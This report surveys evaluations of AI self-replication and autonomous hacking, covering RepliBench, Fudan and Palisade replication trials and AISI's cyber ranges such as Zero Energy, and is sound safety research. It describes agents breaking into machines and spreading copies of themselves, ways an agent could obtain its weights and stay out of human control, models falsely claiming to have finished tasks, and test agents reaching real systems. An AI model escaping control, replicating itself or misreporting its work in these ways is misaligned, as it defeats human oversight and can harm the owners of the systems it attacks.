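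Developers' safety frameworks give autonomous replication less weight than they once did. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces the change. Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't determine whether a model is released.

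RepliBench tests the parts of autonomous replication separately, and in April 2025 the best models still failed some of them. Four months earlier, researchers at Fudan University had announced that much weaker models could already replicate from start to finish. Both results can be right, because the Fudan test left out most of the steps that the models failed in RepliBench.

### How RepliBench divides the threat

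The Institute adapted fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering that starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the conditions that would produce it. It arrived at four capabilities that an agent would need:

- **Obtaining weights:** getting its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of a controlled environment.
- **Replicating onto compute:** setting itself up on new machines.
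- **Obtaining resources:** acquiring the money or computing power to run more copies.
- **Persistence:** keeping its access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

The Institute then divided each capability into smaller parts until it could test them. This produced 20 task families, with either 65 or 86 individual tasks (the announcement gives both numbers). In one family the agent opens an account with a cloud provider, and in another it tries to pass an identity check. The tests ran in closed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

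The best of the seven models tested, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9. These scores are pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which can be much higher than the success rate on a single attempt. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 6.7 per cent of the time has a pass@10 of 50 per cent.

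The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up lasting copies of an agent from scratch.

Models may have failed some tasks for reasons other than inability. The Institute saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious.

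The AI Security Institute concluded that if a model can't do all these tasks, it probably can't replicate, provided that the Institute has divided the threat into the right tasks. It did not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate.

The identity check shows how much the conclusions depend on the way replication is divided into component tasks. The models failed the check, and the Institute inferred that they would have trouble using the ordinary financial system without human help. But an agent wouldn't need to pass the check if it had a human accomplice or broke into other people's machines instead of renting its own.

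### An end-to-end test without the hard steps

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University tested agents built on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy of the agent. They reported that the agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 5 of 10. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and 5 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent.

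The copy in these trials stayed on the machine where the agent was already running. A folder on that machine held the agent's weights, its code and scripts for starting it, and the machine was powerful enough to run two copies at once. The agent did not have to find money, pass an identity check or get past any security. An earlier trial had copied an agent between two machines on a local network, but the researchers moved to a single isolated machine for safety. Pan and colleagues left acquiring resources to future work.

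One RepliBench task family requires more than this whole test did. In "Recursive Replication" the agent must deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and the testers check whether a copy can then do the same task. Pan and colleagues observed chains of copies in separate case studies, but again on the one prepared machine. The label "end-to-end" therefore doesn't show how difficult a test is. In the chocolate example, the organisers could supply ready-tempered chocolate and choose a friend who lives next door. Many beginners would then deliver a perfect box but still fail a test of tempering alone.

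A larger study followed in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues). Of the 32 systems tested, 11 replicated at least once in ten trials, and the best did so in 70 per cent of its trials. The agent now had to move its files into a separate software environment, which stood in for another machine, and install some missing programs. Pan and colleagues include a table to show that their task covers the same capabilities as earlier tests by DeepMind, OpenAI and the evaluation non-profit METR. The table lists which steps each test includes but not how hard they are. For example, logging in with credentials that the testers supplied counts as acquiring resources.

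The Fudan task was stricter than DeepMind's and OpenAI's in one respect, because the agents had to copy themselves instead of installing a stand-in model. Pan and colleagues consider self-copying more dangerous because the copy could then replicate itself.

They also suspect that DeepMind and OpenAI reported low risk because the two companies hadn't elicited their models' full capabilities. That is possible, but the Fudan trials can't establish it, because they used different models on a different task. A higher success rate could come from better elicitation or from an easier test.

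### Planning and recovery

A simplified whole can still reveal failures that separate tasks hide, because assigning a step tells the agent that the step is necessary. The Fudan agents got only a short instruction to replicate and had to work out the steps themselves. In three of the ten Llama trials in 2024, the agent never worked out what a running copy needs. It might have carried out the missing step if testers had assigned that step as a separate task.

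The whole test also shows what happens after a mistake. In one 2024 trial, the agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the process it was running on, which ended the attempt. In another, the network tools it wanted were missing, so it wrote a substitute. That took about seven rounds, but when it later needed something similar, it took only two.

For the 2025 study, the researchers labelled by hand each obstacle in the records and whether the agent had overcome it. The agent built on Llama 3.3 70B overcame around 90 per cent. Agents built on the large Mistral models overcame about twice the share that an agent built on a smaller Mistral model did, and the smaller model's agent never replicated. This supports the claim that recovery matters to the whole task. However, the obstacles were all ordinary software problems and nobody was trying to stop the agents, so the results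 don't show whether they could recover from a security team's actions.

### Progress on the parts

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. These figures measure parts of the threat in simplified, controlled settings. The institute considered models unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without being noticed.

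An average can also rise while an agent still fails a necessary step. An agent with seven perfect scores and four zeros would average 64 per cent, but it couldn't replicate if one of the zeros were on a necessary step. The Institute's breakdown from the third quarter of 2025 suggests that scores were still somewhat uneven in this way. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running.

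### A harder whole in 2026

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, published a test of a longer sequence. The agent had to break into another machine, transfer a model and the agent software to it, and start a working copy there. Air and colleagues believe they were the first to combine the break-in with full replication. Agents built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied themselves, but those built on Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead because they have no access to their own weights.

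The researchers recorded eight milestones but counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. For the Qwen models, the results below leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

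Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took control of the target more often than Qwen3.6-27B but completed the whole task less than half as often. The samples are small, so chance may explain some of that difference, but a component test of hacking would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from the end-to-end test.

The largest Qwen model's success rate fell most between the stages, when the agent that had broken in had to start a second agent and hand over the copying to it. The first agent took control of the target in 64 per cent of runs, but the second found the model's files in only 26 per cent. Testers who gave each agent a prepared starting point could easily have missed this drop.

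Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced a working copy in 81 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs, and counting those as failures would lower its rate to 15 per cent. Excluding refusals is reasonable when measuring capability, since someone determined to misuse a model would look for a way around them.

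Agents succeeded without some steps that component tests might treat as necessary. None had to pass an identity check or pay for anything, so this route avoided the step that every model failed in RepliBench. Agents also skipped a milestone against a second target, where 94 per cent of runs gained full control although only 79 per cent had passed the milestone listed before it. The pass rates would have misled anyone who assumed that every milestone was compulsory.

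Palisade also tested chains of copies. Qwen3.6-27B, given one prompt, spread across four machines in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. That one run shows that a chain is possible but gives no success rate. Results from the largest Qwen model allow a rough estimate. It succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about one complete chain in a thousand. The multiplication is more reliable because the researchers started the later stages from states left by successful agents rather than states made by humans.

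A low success rate per attempt matters less if the agent can try many machines. At 6 per cent, a copy would need to try about 17 machines on average to produce one further copy, assuming that its failures don't alert anybody.

That assumption held in the test because nobody was defending the targets. Each had one planted, easy-to-exploit flaw, no further defences and a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model, which few ordinary web servers have. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Min (2026) reported in Euronews's *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the researchers themselves stressed the artificial conditions. The test therefore covered the middle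 of the threat pathway but not its last part, in which the agent must stay hidden and keep control of its machines.

A test on defended networks would be more convincing. When the Institute announced RepliBench, it listed realistic end-to-end tests as future work and noted that they are hard to build because real systems are complex. Realistic tests are also risky, since agents in several 2026 cyber tests reached real systems.

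A University of Toronto team ran an end-to-end test of a related threat, a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that uses an AI model to choose its attacks. The university's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* describes a closed simulation in which the worm adapted its attack to each device. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that the network had 33 machines with known weaknesses and that each run lasted seven days. People designed this worm to spread, so the experiment is evidence about deliberate misuse and doesn't show whether a model could organise its own replication.

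### METR's case for a continuous measure

Most of these results show only whether the agent replicated. METR, which began as ARC Evals, argued in a March 2024 protocol that a single yes-or-no indicator is a poor basis for decisions about autonomous AI. It wanted a continuous, evenly spaced measure of dangerous capability that developers could use to forecast how capability grows with computing power, define a safety margin, and see how close they were to needing new precautions.

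The protocol also gave a statistical reason. A threshold such as "the model did it at least once" is very noisy. An agent that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs. Two teams that each gave the same agent ten runs would therefore reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. A developer could also repeat the test until it got the result it wanted.

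METR proposed grouping tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 held tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on up to level 6, with each level four times as long as the one before. Adding up the average success rates at all levels gives a total L, which converts to a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60.

A model that scores 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 per cent on the first five levels and zero on the rest has L = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

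The protocol averaged success over runs, although even a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous act may sound like too much. METR reasoned that its tasks were mostly routine, and that an agent would have to do them reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that manages each task one time in ten will almost never complete dozens in a row. This argument is weaker for an agent that keeps its progress and can retry easily. METR distinguished its routine tasks from tasks such as building a bioweapon, where one success in many attempts could be enough.

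METR still measures autonomy with a time horizon but now defines it more simply, as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The tasks cover software, machine learning engineering, cybersecurity and reasoning, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the AI Security Institute has applied the same method to its own cyber tasks. The model must complete each task as a whole, but the horizon measures general ability and does not test replication. Two models with the same horizon could differ in whether they can pass an identity check or keep control of a machine they have broken into.

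## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: from single exercises to whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It began by asking chatbots questions, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and later added cyber ranges, in which a model must attack a whole simulated network. Because AISI gave several models both the single tasks and the ranges, its results allow a cleaner comparison of component and end-to-end tests than the replication studies, in which different teams tested different models.

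AISI could measure a trend over time with the single tasks because it had many of them and could time human experts on them. The ranges showed differences between models that the single tasks had not. Models have since become too capable for both kinds of test. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, the first time it tested them.

### From flags to networks

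A program can mark a capture-the-flag task by checking the string the model submits, so AISI can run many of these tasks on every new model. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

Scores have risen quickly. Models solved apprentice tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

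A model with that score might still be unable to attack a company. AISI added ranges because even an expert task tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks. An evaluator also can't use the 73 per cent to forecast how often a whole attack would succeed. If an attack had 32 compulsory steps, each as hard as an expert task, the product rule would give one success in about 24,000 runs. Most steps are probably easier, and an attacker can usually try again, but the single-task results don't show how much either would raise the success rate.

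The best models had also begun to score about the same on the lower levels. Mythos Preview solved more than 85 per cent of apprentice tasks, a result that UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* describes as broadly comparable to those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. But Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on AISI's first range.

### The Last Ones

That range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company network. The agent starts with access to the network and must take data from a protected internal database. AISI built in a route to the goal, divided it into 32 steps and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, groups the steps into nine milestones.

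An agent that stops after step 20 scores 20, so the range gives a graded result even when no agent finishes. Under pass/fail scoring, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and AISI would have had no sign that one was approaching success. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

The average of 22 steps combines three complete runs with seven incomplete ones. The complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged just under 18, only about two more than the average Opus 4.6 run. An evaluator who saw only those seven would have found a modest improvement and missed that the same model could sometimes take over the whole network.

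A step count doesn't measure the probability of success. A model that averages 22 of 32 steps may be close to finishing, or it may be unable to pass one of the remaining steps. The count also gives every step equal weight, although some take far more skill than others.

Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts give a wide 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate, from about 7 to 65 per cent. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts, with an interval from about 26 to 88 per cent. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone don't show that the newer checkpoint was better.

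If the improvement was real, it may have come from very small gains at each step. By the product rule, raising the average success rate at each of 32 compulsory steps from about 96 to about 98 per cent would raise the success rate for the whole range from 30 to 60 per cent.

The wide interval matters less to someone who wants to rule a threat in. Even at the lowest success rate in the interval, an attacker whose failures had no consequences would need about 15 attempts on average to succeed. The Last Ones had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools and did not penalise an agent for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, and could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

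### Cooling Tower: a skill the test never reached

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs machinery in factories and power stations. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI warned readers not to treat the failure as evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

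An end-to-end test measures a skill needed late in an attack only in runs that get past the early steps. AISI could have started some runs partway through, with the office network already under the agent's control. In April, such a component test would have answered the question that the full range left open.

The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it at all, so this is better evidence of improvement than the change from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones. The count still doesn't show how good the model was at the industrial part. If only three runs got past the office network, the model succeeded every time it reached the machinery, but if all ten did, it failed in seven of them. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs a record of where each run stopped.

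The two results appeared about a month apart, so a developer who had treated the April failure as evidence of safety would soon have seen a new version of the same model overturn that result. AISI points out that a later checkpoint can change an estimate of the best available capability without a new model release.

### What the single tasks did better

AISI used its single tasks to estimate cyber time horizons with METR's method, but at a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

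To get such a figure, AISI first assigns a human completion time to every task. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It then measures a model's success rate across all the tasks and calculates the length at which that rate would be 80 per cent. Finally, it fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the leading models over time,

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

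where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. AISI left out each model in turn to check whether any one was responsible for the faster trend, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

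AISI could not have found this trend with its ranges, because it had only two, and two tasks can't show how a model's success falls as tasks get longer. An unusually easy or hard task has little influence on a result based on dozens of timed tasks, but a single awkward step in either range could change the overall result, as the office network in Cooling Tower did.

The single tasks eventually became too easy to measure the best models. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its limit on computing. A model's time horizon can't be calculated unless it fails some tasks, and these two failed very few. AISI could see that both were far above its February trend, but could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster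 trend.

At that point, The Last Ones could still show differences. GPT-5.5, which was nearly perfect on the longest single tasks, finished the range in only 3 of 10 attempts.

### How token budgets change the results

AISI lifted the limit on how many tokens GPT-5.5 could use. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. An agent uses more of them when it reasons for longer, examines more of a network or tries another approach after a failure.

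AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, and that stronger scaffolds would also raise the scores. Without the cap, however, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The cap keeps old and new models comparable, but a determined attacker would not accept such a limit. AISI allowed 50 million tokens for the expert tasks on which Mythos Preview scored 73 per cent.

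Most people trying to break into a company would be willing to spend more than the 2.5-million-token cap allows. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy tests used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, and the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones would cost $230.

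On the ranges, a larger token budget helps some models more than others. The Decoder describes AISI's chart of steps completed against tokens used on The Last Ones. The curve for the older GPT-4o flattens early, while those for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. Its failed runs therefore show only that it didn't finish within that budget.

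Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a low cap also hides part of their advantage over older ones. A trend fitted under a fixed cap may understate how quickly the threat from a well-funded attacker is growing. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting scores at several token budgets, as AISI does for The Last Ones.

### AgentCyberRange: two long stages, tested separately

An intermediate design divides an attack into a few long stages and tests each from its own starting point. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses two stages. The researchers work at Fudan University, where a related team ran the replication trials on single machines.

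In the first stage, the agent attacks a web application from outside. This stage covers 110 flaws in 15 real applications. In the second, the agent starts from a given entry point and tries to spread through one of eight simulated company networks, which have 156 internal machines in total. Both stages demand much more than a capture-the-flag task. The benchmark is closer to a pair of large component tests than to the end-to-end test Liu and colleagues present it as, because no run has to carry an attack from the first stage into the second.

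They tested six AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex coding agent, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. A single continuous test would not have measured how well agents could spread if they failed to get in, which was the problem with Cooling Tower. Testing the second stage separately let every system attempt it.

The researchers also varied how much they told the agents. In the web tasks, the agent got only the application's address at the first level, was also told which pages had flaws at the second, and was told what type of flaw each page had at the third. In the network tasks, agents were first given a map of the network as extra information, then specific known flaws and hints. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0 per cent on the web tasks and 46.3 per cent on the network tasks. Help with finding the flaws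 doubled its web score, so much of its difficulty with web applications lay in knowing where to look. It still failed two thirds of the web tasks, so it also had trouble using the flaws it knew about.

Multiplying 16.1 per cent by 31.7 per cent, which gives about 5 per cent, is a poor way to estimate how often the agent could complete both stages. The web score is the share of tasks solved, but an attacker needs only one usable way in. The applications contain about seven flaws each on average, so an agent that found 16 per cent of them would find about one per application. Its chance of getting into a given application could be well above 16 per cent, depending on how its successes were spread across applications and whether each flaw gave it enough access to continue.

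Some of the networks contained decoys and defensive software, which The Last Ones lacked. Agents set off decoys, left signs that could alert defenders and often failed to complete chains of steps, although they found ways around some defences. Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems could not yet reliably carry out attacks from end to end. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

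The agents also found real flaws that were not on the researchers' list, including previously unknown ones in popular software. A score based on a list made in advance does not count these flaws, even though they would be just as useful to an attacker.

### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

AISI designed its next major range, Zero Energy, so that an agent would have to make such discoveries. It spent five months building the range with the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research sections are administered separately, and the protections include encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login. Its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research section.

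AISI planted no route to that goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

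AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

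Evaluators can learn more from these perfect records than from the earlier 3 of 10, even though the number of runs is similar. The 95 per cent interval is about 72 to 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 74 to 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models were therefore reliable in the conditions that AISI tested. Their success rates can't show which is better, but the newer model was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much.

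The range took far longer to build than to run. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, according to Diario TI. Twelve runs at the median cost total about $2,000. An automated end-to-end test can therefore fit into a release schedule once the environment exists. Developers of such ranges risk spending months on a test that the next model solves every time and that therefore can't measure further progress.

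### Why nobody could list the steps beforehand

AISI could count steps in The Last Ones because it had built the route and knew each step in order. When designers haven't planted a route, they don't know which actions an agent will need, how many it will need, or whether it can reach the goal. Two successful agents might take routes of different lengths with few steps in common.

The Astra models treated Zero Energy as a research problem. In the technical report quoted by Help Net Security, AISI wrote that they formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Much of such work consists of failed attempts that rule something out, and a step counter set up in advance could not distinguish these from an agent repeating itself without making progress.

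Evaluators have two other ways to measure partial progress. They can reconstruct each run afterwards, which takes expert time, or they can define a few states that every successful attack must pass through. The second method works only if they correctly identify what every attack requires, and an error in Zero Energy showed how easily they can get this wrong.

AISI intended agents to have to take over machines on the outer edge of the network first. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems directly from their starting machine, and AISI's review had missed the fault. If AISI had made control of an outer machine a compulsory milestone, an agent could have failed the milestone and still achieved the goal. A separate test of that first step would have had the same problem, because failing it would not have shown whether a model could carry out the rest of the attack. Barnett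 and Thiergart's objection to proxy tasks predicts this problem.

AISI says the fault also meant that the models in effect started from a position of "assumed compromise", although they still had no login. The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models can do after gaining a position inside such a network, but not that they could get in from outside. Mathur reports that AISI plans to improve the isolation in the next version and test agents from both outside and inside the network. The inside tests would still be informative if every agent failed from outside.

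### What the range left out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI system to respond to an attack. Having one could have changed the result completely, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for a team that noticed the attack to disconnect machines or block the agent. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects that defenders could detect such attacks but says detection helps only if they respond.

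The simulation was easier than some real networks in other ways. AISI switched off one of Windows' built-in security features because it did not work well in the simulated environment, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users or old equipment, and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services. Some of these differences could make a real attack easier or harder. Old equipment, for example, often gives an attacker more ways in.

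AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do without the restrictions that public users of the released versions would face.

AISI considers the results a minimum, since better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person directing the agent could all improve performance. It did not measure uplift for human attackers. It also ran every test with the internet off, which may have held the agents back because they could not look anything up. AISI had tightened internet restrictions after agents in an earlier evaluation took action against real systems, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

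Haigh said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help.

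### Gradual gains on one set of tests, a sudden jump on another

Irregular, a commercial evaluation company, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on its own tests. The table shows the results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* alongside those from Zero Energy. The FrontierCyber challenges use real software and hardware without planted flaws, and CyScenarioBench has longer scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
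|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% (11 of 11 completed runs) |

On Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra's success rates were between 2 and 4.5 times those of the older model, except on the elite challenges, which neither model solved. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Nobody could have predicted that last result from the first five rows alone. Gains that multiply across the steps of a long task can produce such a jump, as Højmark and colleagues suggested.

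GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record against the hardened Zero Energy network but failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges, so someone who saw only the Zero Energy result would overestimate its ability to break into other hardened targets. A range has only one network and one goal, so it can't show how performance varies across targets the way a set of separate challenges can. Irregular's difficulty labels may be unreliable, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

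OpenAI's definition of dangerous cyber capability uses both kinds of evidence. Under its safety framework, a model can reach the highest level, Critical, in either of two ways. The first is to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, which evaluators can test one system at a time. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) describes the second as devising and carrying out new attack strategies against protected targets. Only a test that covers most of an attack can provide direct evidence of this second capability.

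AISI's researchers said the Zero Energy results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI had already given them that rating and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. The range results therefore separated the models at the same point as OpenAI's own assessment. So far, this agreement is based on three models from one company, and AISI expects to test models from other developers.

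## Attack-chain analysis: testing the steps that hold attackers back

When a model takes over a simulated network, defenders learn that it can do so, but not which part of the attack has become easier or where to strengthen their defences. They can learn both by testing the steps that limit attackers, as in the Frontier Model Forum's bottleneck assessments.

Suppose an attack has five compulsory steps. An attacker passes four of them 90 per cent of the time and the fifth only 2 per cent of the time, so by the product rule the whole attack succeeds 1.3 per cent of the time. A model that made the four easy steps certain to succeed would raise that to 2 per cent. A model that raised the hard step from 2 to 20 per cent would raise it to 13 per cent. An evaluator who knows which step is hard can therefore learn most of what they need to know about how much a model helps the attacker by testing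 that step alone. It is difficult, however, to identify that step and to notice when it stops being the hard one.

### How Google DeepMind chose the steps

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. Their basket contains typical cyberattacks, and the price is what an attacker has to spend on each stage.

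To choose which attacks to study, the Google DeepMind researchers analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They also used incident records from Google's threat intelligence staff and its security firm Mandiant. They chose seven types of attack, favouring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These included phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a service until it stops working) and attacks on previously unknown software flaws.

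The researchers divided attacks into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. For 13 major attacks since 2010, ten of Google's offensive security specialists estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The specialists then reviewed one another's estimates. The researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources.

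| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious software | 9 of 13 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 of 13 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 of 13 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain access | 4 of 13 | 9.8% |
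| Delivery | Gets the software to the target | 4 of 13 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | Directs the software remotely | 3 of 13 | 6.4% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 of 13 | 3.2% |

These shares limit how much a model can save an attacker. If the model eliminates the cost of a stage with share s, the same budget pays for 1 / (1 − s) times as many attacks. Eliminating the cost of weaponisation would allow about 60 per cent more attacks, compared with only 3 per cent more for installation. On these figures, an evaluator with time for only one test should test weaponisation.

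However, we can't infer from a stage's cost whether it stops attackers. Even a cheap stage can stop an amateur completely. The estimates describe what a competent professional would spend repeating attacks that other professionals had already carried out. An amateur who can't write malicious software at all would gain far more from free weaponisation than the estimated factor of 1.6. The averages also depend on a few cases. Without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage attack, the share for actions on objectives drops from 17.6 to 11 per cent.

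### What the challenges measured

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The challenges were unpublished, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. Allowed 30 commands per challenge, it solved both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed.

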